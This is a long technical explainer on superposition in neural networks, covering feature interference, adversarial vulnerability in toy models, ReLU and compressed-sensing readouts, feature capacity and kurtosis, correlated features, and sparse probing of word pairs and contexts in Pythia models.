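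Dense features weaken the guarantee because they count towards k on almost every input. Adding 240 of them to the 20 sparse features raises k from 20 to 260, which multiplies the required width by 169.

### Small changes that add up

Someone who can choose the input can deliberately produce the unlucky combinations of features that are rare in ordinary data. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a network answer wrongly, although a person would still classify it correctly. Superposition is one possible explanation for why such small changes are enough. If a target feature overlaps many others, slight changes to each of the others add up to a large change in the target's reading when they all push it in the same direction.

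With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions and random directions, changing each of the other 9,999 features by 0.0017 can shift a reading by 0.5. A shift of 0.1, one step on the finer scale, takes changes of 0.00035. These changes make nearly every feature nonzero, so a guarantee for sparse inputs no longer applies. The calculation also assumes someone can adjust each feature separately, which may not be possible with real inputs.

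A negative bias usually protects a network by suppressing small spurious readings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how this protection can fail when a coordinated set of small contributions adds up to more than the bias, which has a fixed size. The wrong readings then become inputs to the next layer, where the same thing can happen again.

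Evidence from toy models supports this mechanism. Elhage and colleagues found that a toy model became more vulnerable to adversarial changes to its input as its features became sparser and it packed more of them into each dimension. Shi and colleagues report that this vulnerability more than tripled for changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

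Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with stronger attacks on models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Varying sparsity also changes the test inputs, which makes the comparison less clean. To test the reverse effect, Gorton and Lewis also trained models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, features interfered twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The models trained on the mixture were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness evidently depends on more than the total amount of overlap.

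The arrangement of the overlaps matters as well, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show with a small classification task. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. For a change of limited length, the most effective way to move the answer from one class to another is to change each piece of evidence in proportion to

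(direction of the evidence's own class) · (direction of the target class − direction of the original class)

If all the directions are perpendicular and of equal length, the best attack changes the evidence for only the original and target classes, but if they overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0.

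The task let Stevinson and colleagues recompute the correct class after each change, so they counted an attack as successful only if the correct class had stayed the same. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. At a fixed width, robustness fell as the number of classes grew. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

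*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an older account that does not involve superposition. It analyses a yes-or-no label with one cue that is right 95% of the time and many very weak cues. Each weak cue is a number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label. With 10,000 weak cues and η = 0.03, a single cue gives the right label about 51% of the time, but their average gives it more than 99% of the time. Shifting every weak cue by 0.06 against the label reverses the average's usual sign, and its accuracy falls below 1%.

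Each weak cue has its own coordinate here, so nothing overlaps. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against such shifts. A wider network would not help, because the weakness comes from relying on weak cues at all. A classifier that used only the reliable cue would be robust, with 95% ordinary accuracy.

In both accounts, many small contributions add up at a single readout, but the toy tasks differ in how they define the correct answer. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the evidence determines the answer, so shifting enough genuine evidence changes the correct class and does not count as an attack. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the cues are only correlated with the label, and the label stays the same when the cues shift.

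Both accounts also predict that attacks will transfer between networks. Tsipras and colleagues expect this because networks trained on similar data rely on the same cues. But Stevinson and colleagues found that similar data was not enough in a task where superposition was the source of the vulnerability. When the input features were independent, only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on the same kind of data, because each network arranged its directions differently. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

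Both mechanisms can change the value of a concept such as "this text is French". In the earlier example with 400 cues, removing 40 of the 240 cues in an average French text lowers its log-odds from 32 to zero, however wide the network is. If the network then stores the total along a direction that overlaps others, changes to unrelated features can also change it.

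## What a nonlinear readout can repair

A later layer can apply a ReLU to a reading before using it, which removes any interference that makes the reading negative. In some arrangements of feature directions, this removes all the interference from a single active feature, and interference then affects graded features no more than binary ones.

### Opposite pairs and triangles

The earlier code for two yes-or-no features in opposite directions, h = f1 − f2, also works for graded features that are never negative. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.2, the ReLU readout returns 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The readout is exact at every strength because the interference is always negative, so the ReLU sets it to 0.

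If both features are active, with values of 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the readout returns 0.5 and 0. Both errors equal the smaller of the two values. Two active binary features cancel completely, but graded values usually cancel only in part, so the readout recovers graded features more accurately on average. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, and active graded values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, R² is about 0.97 for graded features and 0.95 for binary ones. At 30%, it is 0.81 for graded features and 0.57 for binary ones. In this arrangement, interference causes less error for graded features, contrary to the general claim of Gurnee and colleagues.

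The values must not be negative, however, because −0.5 of the first feature gives the same h as 0.5 of the second. Log-odds can be negative, so a network that stored the evidence for French in an opposite pair would first have to set negative log-odds to zero, which would remove the information about how unlikely French is.

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, behave similarly. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so a single active feature with value t reads as t along its own direction and −t/2 along each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and Shi and colleagues point out that this makes recovery exact at every strength.

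When two of the three features are active, each lowers the other's reading by half its own value. Values of 0.8 and 0.6 read as 0.5 and 0.2, and a feature less than half as strong as the other disappears. Binary features are easier to recover, because two that are present both read as 0.5 and a cutoff at 0.25 detects them. The code fails only when all three are present and cancel. Three equally active graded features also cancel, and the error grows without limit as their common value grows.

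Elhage and colleagues observe that when only one feature is active, a ReLU removes negative interference by setting it to zero. They use this to explain why their trained toy models have negative rather than positive overlaps where possible. But an m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions without any positive overlap, arranged as opposite pairs along m perpendicular axes. With more than 2m features, some pair must overlap positively, and a ReLU alone can't remove the resulting interference.

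### How a pentagon loses small values

In a plane, a fifth feature forces a positive overlap. In a regular pentagon, a single active feature with value 1 causes a false reading of 0.309 for each of its two neighbours. A negative bias can remove these false readings. If x is the raw reading, the readout

ReLU(1.447x − 0.447)

returns 0 when x is 0.309 and 1 when x is 1. It is exact for binary features as long as only one is present. For a graded feature, it turns a value of 0.5 into 0.28 and erases everything below 0.309, because a weak feature gives the same raw reading as a strong neighbour. Elhage and colleagues found a mild version of this readout in their trained pentagons, which had a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions to compensate.

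A small bias is a reasonable compromise for graded values. Suppose one feature is active, its value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each readout below returns 1 for a value of 1. Without a bias, the false readings for the two neighbours add up to a squared error of 19% of the active feature's mean square. The full bias removes these false readings but causes an error of 10% in the active feature's own reading. A smaller bias, which sets only values below about 0.19 to zero, reduces the total error to about 5%. Binary features need no compromise because the full bias causes no error for them.

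With n evenly spaced directions, neighbours overlap by cos(360/n degrees), and a readout that removes the interference between them erases every value below that:

| Directions in the plane | Values erased | Reading for a value of 0.9 | Squared error as a share of the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.31 | 0.86 | 10% |
| 6 | below 0.50 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 8 | below 0.71 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 12 | below 0.87 | 0.25 | 75% |

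The last column again assumes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the error equal to the square of the overlap. Ignoring the feature would give an error of 100%, so storing graded features in twelve directions achieves little with this readout.

A binary feature reads as exactly 1 in every row. A plane can therefore hold any number of binary features if only one is present at a time and the readings are precise enough. The required precision rises quickly with the number of directions, because the gap between a present feature's reading and its neighbour's false reading shrinks, reaching 0.13 with twelve directions. If noise in the raw readings has a standard deviation of 0.01, the plane can hold 17 binary features with the margin of 3.1 standard deviations used earlier.

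A second ReLU can repair some of the damage to graded values. In the pentagon, the readout

ReLU(2.62(x − 0.309)) − ReLU(1.62(x − 0.5))

is exact for values of 0.5 and above, although it still erases those below 0.309. A graded feature that is either absent or has a value of at least 0.5 is therefore no harder to store in a pentagon than a binary one, as long as only one feature is active. The important property is the gap between "absent" and "weakly present", and the number of possible values above the gap makes no difference. The cues for "social security" produce such a gap, but a few weak cues for French do not.

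### Memorised examples in two dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of two sets of toy models also suggests that binary features pack more densely than graded ones. The graded features came from Elhage and colleagues, who drew values uniformly between 0 and 1. They call this choice arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also have been natural. The binary features came from a follow-up study of memorisation.

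In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model on datasets of limited size. Each example was a list of 10,000 features, each with a 0.1% probability of being nonzero, so about ten were active per example. They rescaled every example to length 1. The model had to compress each example into a few dimensions, two in the simplest case, and then rebuild it.

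With small datasets, the model memorised whole examples instead of learning features. The activation vectors of T examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, while the feature directions looked disorderly. With unlimited numerical precision, the model could memorise any number of examples this way, provided they were perpendicular to one another and equally long. With large datasets, it arranged five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

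Two outside researchers replicated the main pattern, one of them with a tenth as many features. The other found that the model began to learn individual features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original experiment, and could not explain the difference.

The same two dimensions can thus hold either five graded features or many memorised examples. A memorised example acts as a binary feature because the rescaling fixes its strength. The comparison is complicated because memorised examples also never occur together, which Henighan and colleagues give as a reason to expect memorisation to suit superposition.

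The polygon calculations separate the effects of fixed strength and mutual exclusion. With one ReLU per feature, mutual exclusion does not preserve graded values, since the losses in the table occur even though only one feature is active at a time. Fixed strength alone does not prevent errors either. With twelve directions, two neighbouring binary features that are both present read as 1.87 each, but the absent features on either side of them read as 1.37, more than a single present feature would give. Two opposite features cancel completely when both are present.

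The pentagon can represent some pairs of features together but not others. If two neighbouring features are present, each reads as 1.31 and the other three readings are negative. If two features that are not neighbours are present, each reads as only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads as 0.62. With this simple readout, dense packing in a plane therefore depends on the features having a fixed strength and being mutually exclusive.

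### Changing the spread of the values

A cleaner comparison keeps the features independent and equally sparse, and changes only the values they take when active. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) provides a theory for this comparison. It uses the same ReLU model with up to thousands of dimensions, and treats the mean and variance of the active values as adjustable parameters. In its main experiments, active values are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

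With thousands of features, the interference in each reading approximately follows a bell curve. Most features are absent from any given input, so the readout needs a negative bias of a few standard deviations to suppress their false readings. This bias also lowers the reading of every active feature by the same amount, b. Multiplying the readings by a constant slightly above 1 can compensate exactly if all active values are the same. If they vary, the best multiplier still leaves a mean squared error of

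b² × variance / (variance + mean²)

where the mean and variance are those of the active values. The fraction is 0 for binary features, about 0.04 for values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and 0.25 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

With 10,000 features, 50 active on average, and the best bias for each distribution, the approximation for wide layers gives a total error, relative to the mean square of the values, that is about 1.4 times as large for values between 0.5 and 1 as for binary values, and about 2.8 times as large for values between 0 and 1. The relative error is therefore larger for graded features, as Gurnee and colleagues argued, and the increase comes mainly from values close to zero.

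These ratios understate the advantage of binary features when a later layer uses only whether each feature is present, because the error that remains for binary features is interference in the readings of present features, and a cutoff would remove most of it. The theory is also only approximate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a related formula, for the width at which the model begins to represent every feature, does not capture how that width changes with the spread of the values.

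### Using several readings together

All of these readouts process each reading separately, which discards useful information. In the pentagon, a weak feature and a strong neighbour can give the same reading along one direction, but they produce different activation vectors. Suppose the feature's direction lies along the horizontal axis, and h1 and h2 are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the activation vector. The readout

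ReLU(h1 − 0.325|h2|)

returns the feature's value exactly at every strength, and returns 0 if any other single feature is active. It works because an active neighbour changes h2 as well as h1. The readout is also exact when two neighbouring features are active together, though not when the two are further apart. Since |h2| equals ReLU(h2) + ReLU(−h2), a network can compute this with two successive ReLU steps.

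A similar method repairs the triangle. Subtracting the smallest of the three readings from all three, then dividing by 1.5, recovers the values exactly whenever at least one feature is absent. In the example with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the readings are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. The subtraction gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0, and the division gives the original values.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, extends this idea to many dimensions and is a serious objection to the claim that graded features are harder to store. Suppose two different inputs, each with at most k active features, produced the same activation vector. Their feature values would differ in at most 2k places, and the directions for those features, weighted by the differences, would add up to zero. So if no set of 2k or fewer directions can add up to zero with nonzero weights, every such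 input has a different activation vector. This holds for any real feature values, including negative and very small ones.

Directions in general position satisfy this condition once the layer has 2k dimensions, or 40 for inputs with 20 active features. But finding the active features by trial and error is impractical, because there are about 4 × 10^61 ways to choose 20 features from 10,000.

A method called basis pursuit makes the search practical at a greater width. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. It recovers the true values exactly if the directions meet a condition known as restricted isometry, which requires any small set of directions to behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Suitable random directions meet this condition at a width of order

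k log(d/k)

where d is the number of features. With 20 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 124. The bound omits a constant factor, so the actual requirement might be a few hundred dimensions, compared with about 59,000 for the linear guarantee described earlier. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of decoder, since a fixed linear map treats every input in the same way, whereas basis pursuit works out which features are active on each one.

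Whether a decoder can recover the features still depends on their directions. No decoder can recover the features in the triangle if all three may be active at once, even though their directions are as far apart as possible. But if the directions are suitable, the features are sparse enough, and there is no noise, graded features need no more width than this. The loss of small values in the pentagon is therefore partly a limitation of simple readouts.

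### What a layer can do in practice

A standard layer applies one linear map and then a nonlinearity to each result separately, so a single layer can't carry out basis pursuit. Sparse decoders usually work in rounds, in which they estimate the feature values, calculate the activation vector those values would produce, and use the difference from the actual vector to correct the estimate. Each round resembles a layer with a negative bias and a ReLU, but it needs one unit per feature. The smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons in each layer, too few for 10,000 features to have one each. A layer could still apply the method to the smaller set of features it needs.

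Even one correction can make weak features much easier to read. Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and stores 10,000 features in random directions, with ten active at strength 1 and ten at strength 0.1. Interference in the raw readings has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which hides the weak features but leaves the strong ones easy to identify. A decoder can then solve for the ten strong values jointly and subtract their contributions from the activation vector. This reduces the interference to about 0.01, so the weak features stand out.

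Guo and colleagues found a partial resemblance to compressed sensing in models with only one ReLU step. The width at which their trained models began to represent every feature grew roughly as k log(d/k), with k now the average number of active features. Above that width, however, the models' error fell only in proportion to 1/m, whereas basis pursuit is exact once the layer is wide enough. Their models could not make a second correction, so the results leave open whether deeper networks learn to do so.

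Noise limits any decoder, including basis pursuit. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) observes that small errors in the activation vector cause proportionally small errors in the decoded values. Basis pursuit has a similar property when modified to allow for noise. But a small error can still make an absent feature look weakly present. If each of 10,000 readings has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest false reading is typically about 0.2. A feature with a value of 0.1 is then practically indistinguishable from an absent one, while a binary feature with a value of 1 remains easy to detect.

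Dense features can act as this kind of noise. The 240 dense features in the earlier example cause errors with a standard deviation of about 0.16, which can hide values below about 0.6 across 10,000 readings. A decoder that is given the directions of the dense features can solve for their values as well, but this uses up 240 of the layer's 768 dimensions.

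## Which features a toy model lets share dimensions

A readout can use only the directions that training produces. A network with more useful features than dimensions can give a feature its own dimension, have it share one with other features, or leave it out. Whether graded features are less likely to share dimensions than binary ones depends on how much each option adds to the training loss.

### Dropping a feature or tolerating its interference

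In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues gave every feature an importance, which is the weight of its squared error in the loss. For a purely linear version of the model, the loss is roughly

(the sum, over every feature i, of Ii (1 − |wi|²)²) + (the sum, over every ordered pair of different features i and j, of Ij (wi · wj)²)

where Ii is the importance of feature i and |wi| is the length of its direction. The first sum is the cost of dropping or shrinking features. It equals the feature's importance if the direction has length 0, and it vanishes at length 1. The second sum is the cost of interference.

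A linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. For example, with two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, giving the dimension to one feature results in a loss of 1. The best shared arrangement, in which both directions have a squared length of 0.5, also results in a loss of 1.

A ReLU reduces the error from sharing a dimension because it removes negative interference. For the earlier code with two binary features in opposite directions, each present with probability p, Shi and colleagues give a total squared error of 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and always reading the other as 0. Guessing the dropped feature's average instead of 0 reduces the error to p(1 − p), so sharing then gives a lower error if p is below one third.

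If active values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, sharing pays up to a density of 57%, because two active graded features usually cancel only in part. Unequal importance makes sharing less attractive, because the more important feature suffers interference for the sake of the less important one. The table shows how much more or less important than the first feature the second can be before sharing stops paying:

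| Density of both features | Binary | Graded, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 to 18 times | 0.03 to 38 times |
| 20% | 0.33 to 3 times | 0.13 to 7.5 times |
| 40% | never pays | 0.4 to 2.5 times |

### Sparsity and importance in trained models

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the model represented only the five most important ones, each in its own dimension. As the features became sparser, the model represented more of them by putting pairs in opposite directions along the same dimension, starting with less important features. The most important features kept their own dimensions at first, but at the highest sparsity all the features shared dimensions.

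"Toy Models of Superposition" locates the boundaries between these outcomes by training models with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's and the density of both from 100% to 1%. The length of the second feature's direction and its overlap with the first's change abruptly at the boundaries, where one arrangement's loss falls below another's.

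Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind who replicated some of these experiments, solved this case exactly for models without a bias. He also found that when both features are dense and important, their directions can be nearly identical, with weights of about 0.71. The model then stores the sum of the two features and outputs half of that sum for each. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

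Density also affects how features divide a shared space. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed the density of one. The other directions moved away from it as it became denser and closer to it as it became sparser. At about 2.5 times the original sparsity, the model stopped representing that feature and arranged the remaining four in opposite pairs.

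### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe these outcomes as the division of a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Ci = (wi · wi)² / (the sum, over every feature j including i, of (wi · wj)²)

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension allocated to it. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and by convention 0 for a dropped feature. It is 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair and 2/5 for each one in a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity dimensionality.

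The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. The dot products of all pairs of directions form a square table whose rows span at most m dimensions, because the directions themselves do. Ci is the square of the ith entry in row i after that row is scaled to length 1. That scaled entry is no larger than the length of the projection of the unit vector along the ith coordinate axis onto the span of the rows, and the squared lengths of these projections add up to the dimension of the span.

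For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a feature's capacity also equals the squared correlation between its value and its raw reading. A nonlinear readout can recover more of the value than this correlation indicates, as a ReLU does for pairs of features that point in opposite directions.

A model that minimises its loss allocates capacity to the features where a little more would reduce the loss most. If the benefit diminishes as a feature receives more capacity, the model spreads capacity across features until a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this common amount when the feature's capacity reaches 1. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less. If the benefit instead grows with capacity, the loss is lowest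 when capacity is concentrated on a few features, and none of them share dimensions.

### The kurtosis threshold

Whether the benefit diminishes depends on how a feature's values are distributed, and Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a model simple enough to solve. Its target is a single number, the sum of vi xi² over all features, where xi is the value of feature i and vi its importance. The model has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the model adds up the squares and a bias. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss with the best bias is

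(k − 1) × (the sum, over every feature i, of (|wi|² − vi)²) + 2 × (the sum, over every ordered pair of different features i and j, of (wi · wj)²)

where wi lists the weights from feature i to each neuron, and k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean divided by its squared variance. Kurtosis is high when rare, large deviations account for most of the variance.

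As in the linear model, the first sum measures how badly the model represents each feature and the second measures interference. Interference adds products such as x1x2 to the output, which are not part of the target. These products have a variance of 1 whatever the kurtosis k, while the squares the model should reproduce have a variance of k − 1. A higher kurtosis therefore increases the loss from dropping a feature but not the loss from interference.

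Suppose two features, each with importance 1 and kurtosis k, must use a single neuron. Giving the neuron to one feature results in a loss of k − 1, and the best way of sharing it results in a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Sharing therefore has the lower loss when k is greater than 3. At exactly 3, the two losses are equal, as they always are in the linear model. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for any number of features and neurons. At a kurtosis of 3 or below, the most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none.

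Above the threshold, features share dimensions if their importance falls within a certain range. In one example with six features and three neurons, five features have importance 1 and the sixth feature's importance varies. At a kurtosis of 8.1, the sixth feature shares dimensions if its importance is between 0.39 and 1.76. At a kurtosis of 16.3, the range widens to between 0.20 and 2.09.

### Dense evidence and rare concepts

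Shifting or rescaling a feature does not change its kurtosis, so the threshold also applies to features whose mean is not 0. A binary feature present with probability p has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which exceeds 3 if the feature is present on less than about 21% of inputs. The same is true if it is absent on less than about 21%, because rare absences concentrate the variance as much as rare appearances do.

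A graded feature passes more easily. If its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can be active on up to about 41% of inputs. The table compares these features with the log-odds from the earlier French example, calculated from 100 independent cues:

| Feature | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Binary, present on 50% of inputs | 1.0 |
| Binary, present on 10% | 8.1 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1, active on 10% | 16.3 |
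| Sum of many weak cues, within one kind of text | about 3 |
| Log-odds of French, half of texts French | 1.7 |
| Log-odds of French, 5% of texts French | 5.9 |
| The same, with negative log-odds set to 0 | 43 |

In the toy model, letting a feature share dimensions reduces the loss only if the feature's kurtosis is above 3. A dense sum of many weak cues is close to a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of exactly 3, so sharing doesn't help. If half the texts are French, the log-odds that a text is French have two peaks and an even lower kurtosis. If French is rare, the kurtosis of the log-odds is above 3. After a ReLU removes the negative values, it is above 18, the kurtosis of a binary feature present on 5% of texts.

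In this model, therefore, density prevents features from sharing dimensions, so a rare concept may share them even if the network infers it from weak cues. This is an inference from the formula, since Scherlis and colleagues did not study features built from weak cues. It partly conflicts with Gurnee and colleagues, who expected such concepts to be hard to store in superposition because their values are graded.

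The loss is a squared error, so small values contribute little to it, and the conflict is smaller than it looks. A model can let a graded feature share a dimension and still recover its small values poorly, as in the pentagon arrangement. The threshold marks when sharing reduces the loss, but a later layer may not be able to distinguish weak evidence from none under the same conditions.

Making a concept rarer raises its kurtosis but also makes the model more likely to drop it. The model rescales every feature to a variance of 1, so a feature that varies little in the original data, as a rare one does, has low importance after rescaling.

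The exact threshold depends on having independent features, quadratic neurons and a single output. It also describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. Scherlis and colleagues trained models with ReLU and GELU neurons and again found an abrupt switch between dropped and dedicated features at mild sparsity, and a region of sharing at higher sparsity. Features shared dimensions more readily in the models of Elhage and colleagues, which store features rather than compute with them. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

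### Features that occur together

The cues for a concept tend to occur together because the concept makes all of them more likely. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because concepts are related. In its example, the features for a hand game interfere with one another, and the features for a coin do too, but the two sets do not interfere with each other.

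Elhage and colleagues studied sets of features that were always active together, though with unrelated strengths. Their models tended to give the features in a set perpendicular directions. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and most of the interference was between the sets. Features that never occurred together tended to form pairs with opposite directions.

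When there was too little room for perpendicular directions, the models placed correlated features side by side. With three correlated pairs in a plane, the directions formed a hexagon as long as each pair was active on no more than about 5% of inputs. Above that density, pairs began to collapse, meaning the model stored only the sum of the two features. One pair collapsed at densities of about 5% to 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three above 25%.

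Correlations also lead different networks to arrange their features similarly, which is why attacks transferred between them in the experiments described earlier. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., 2025) measured this similarity by comparing the angles between class directions in ten models for each kind of data. With six classes in two dimensions, the angles in different models had an average correlation of 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when correlations linked all the inputs.

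### Interference that helps

Side-by-side directions cause positive interference, which can improve the readings, as it did for "December" and "Christmas" in the earlier example.

Suppose ten words always occur together and a linear model stores them in one dimension, using the same vector of squared length 0.1 for each word. When all ten are present, each word contributes 0.1 to its own reading and the other nine together add 0.9, so every reading is exactly 1. The ten vectors have a total squared length of 1, whereas ten vectors of length 1 in separate dimensions would have a total of 10.

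Prieto and colleagues show that the best linear model with m dimensions recovers every feature exactly whenever the data vary along no more than m directions. If a feature's direction has length |wi|, a fraction |wi|² of its recovered value comes from the feature itself and the rest comes from interference. The squared lengths add up to m, compared with about d if each of d features has length 1 and a ReLU filters out the interference. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours arrangements in which interference helps recover the features.

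Prieto and colleagues tested this on real text, where the correlations are less tidy. They trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues on 1.6 million samples, each recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, where there was more room to separate the words, but returned with weight decay.

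The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear together. None of their directions were perpendicular, but a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Recovering most other words depended more on the ReLU. With an R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words in the 800-dimensional model, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

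Readings of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames depended heavily on context. Each word had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary samples but close to 0 when it was the only word in the input. The other words made the reading more accurate in 81% of the samples containing "Beatles" and in the same share of those containing "Christmas", which had a reading of only 0.2 when it appeared alone.

Isolated words get low readings partly because the readout has to avoid false positives. In the ten-word example, if nine words are present and one is missing, all ten still read as 0.9. A readout that returns 0 for the missing word and 1 when all ten are present has to subtract 0.9 and multiply the remainder by 10. It then returns 0 for every word unless all ten are present. The trained models showed a milder version of this tradeoff, with a negative bias that suppressed "Christmas" in passages that mentioned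 December but not Christmas.

Words with an R² below 0.3 still appeared in the right clusters, so a meaningful position in the geometry does not imply an accurate value. The model had apparently learned which other words they tend to appear with before it had enough capacity to represent the words themselves.

### What this implies for weak cues

Sharing a direction can be an advantage for cues of the same concept. If every cue for French points in the same direction, with a length proportional to its weight of evidence, the cues add up to the log-odds of French, apart from a constant. Their overlap thus lets the activation vector hold a graded value.

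Correlations between weak cues may be enough to produce such a direction. In the French example, with equal numbers of French and other texts, the correlation between any two cues is only 0.04, but the sum of all 400 cues has about 18 times the variance of any other combination of the same length. A linear model with one spare dimension would therefore store the sum. The sum would explain only about 4% of each cue's variance, so the model would keep the evidence for French and lose nearly all information about which words supplied it. Prieto and colleagues did not test whether their models represent concepts this way, and in a real model the sum would have to compete with other features for dimensions.

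Sharing a direction has a drawback when one cue occurs without the others. A French surname in an English article adds a little to the shared direction, and a later layer reading that direction cannot distinguish the surname from any other cue of equal weight. If the task requires only the language of the text, the layer can ignore the surname as weak evidence. If the task requires the surname itself, the surname must have some capacity of its own.

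## Word sequences and contexts in trained language models

Researchers don't have a list of the features a trained language model stores, as they do for a toy model, so they choose properties that people can name and search for those. Gurnee and colleagues found that word sequences such as "social security" shared neurons in the early layers, while contexts such as French or Go code seemed to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers. This pattern fits their claim that graded features are harder to store in superposition, but word sequences and contexts also differ in other ways that could explain it.

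### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron carries most of the information about a property, whereas if accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is spread over many neurons. They probed seven Pythia models, which have between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons, for properties including the language of a text, parts of speech, word pairs, and facts about people such as their occupation.

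The best single neuron had an F1 score of 0.83 on held-out data, and the best eight had about 0.90, averaged over models and properties using the best layer for each. A random neuron scored 0.57, and eight random neurons scored 0.76. Much of the information is therefore available from neurons with no special connection to the property, so a good score is only a reason to examine a neuron more closely.

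### Word pairs in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 word pairs, such as "social security", because the words mean something different together than apart. For each pair, they collected 2,000 passages ending with the pair, 4,000 ending with the first word and a different second word, and 4,000 ending with the second word after a different first word. Many individual neurons separated the pair from the other endings almost perfectly.

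In a larger collection of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated sequences. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A later layer therefore has to combine several such neurons, as in the earlier "social security" example.

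Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence of superposition, so Gurnee and colleagues offer two further arguments. They argue that the models recognise more phrases and names than they have neurons, though they consider this evident and did not count them. They also found that single neurons predicted the word pairs better than random combinations of neurons did. This suggests that the features partly align with neurons, which would not happen if the features were a randomly rotated set of perpendicular directions.

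They also looked for traces of superposition in the models' weights. Suppose a plane holds n binary features, only one of which is present at a time, in evenly spaced directions. For a ReLU readout to recover them exactly, the squared length of the directions must be 1/(1 − c) and the bias must be −c/(1 − c), where c is the cosine of 360/n degrees. With five features, this is the pentagon readout described earlier. As n grows, the weights get longer and the bias becomes more negative:

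| Features in the plane | Length of each direction | Bias | Length × bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 8 | 1.85 | −2.41 | −4.5 |
| 12 | 2.73 | −6.46 | −17.7 |

Gurnee and colleagues calculated this product for every neuron in all seven models, using the length of its input weights. (The formula they print for the product gives only the bias, but the bias and the product both fall as n grows, so the prediction is the same.) Large weights and strongly negative biases were most common in the early layers. They concluded that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

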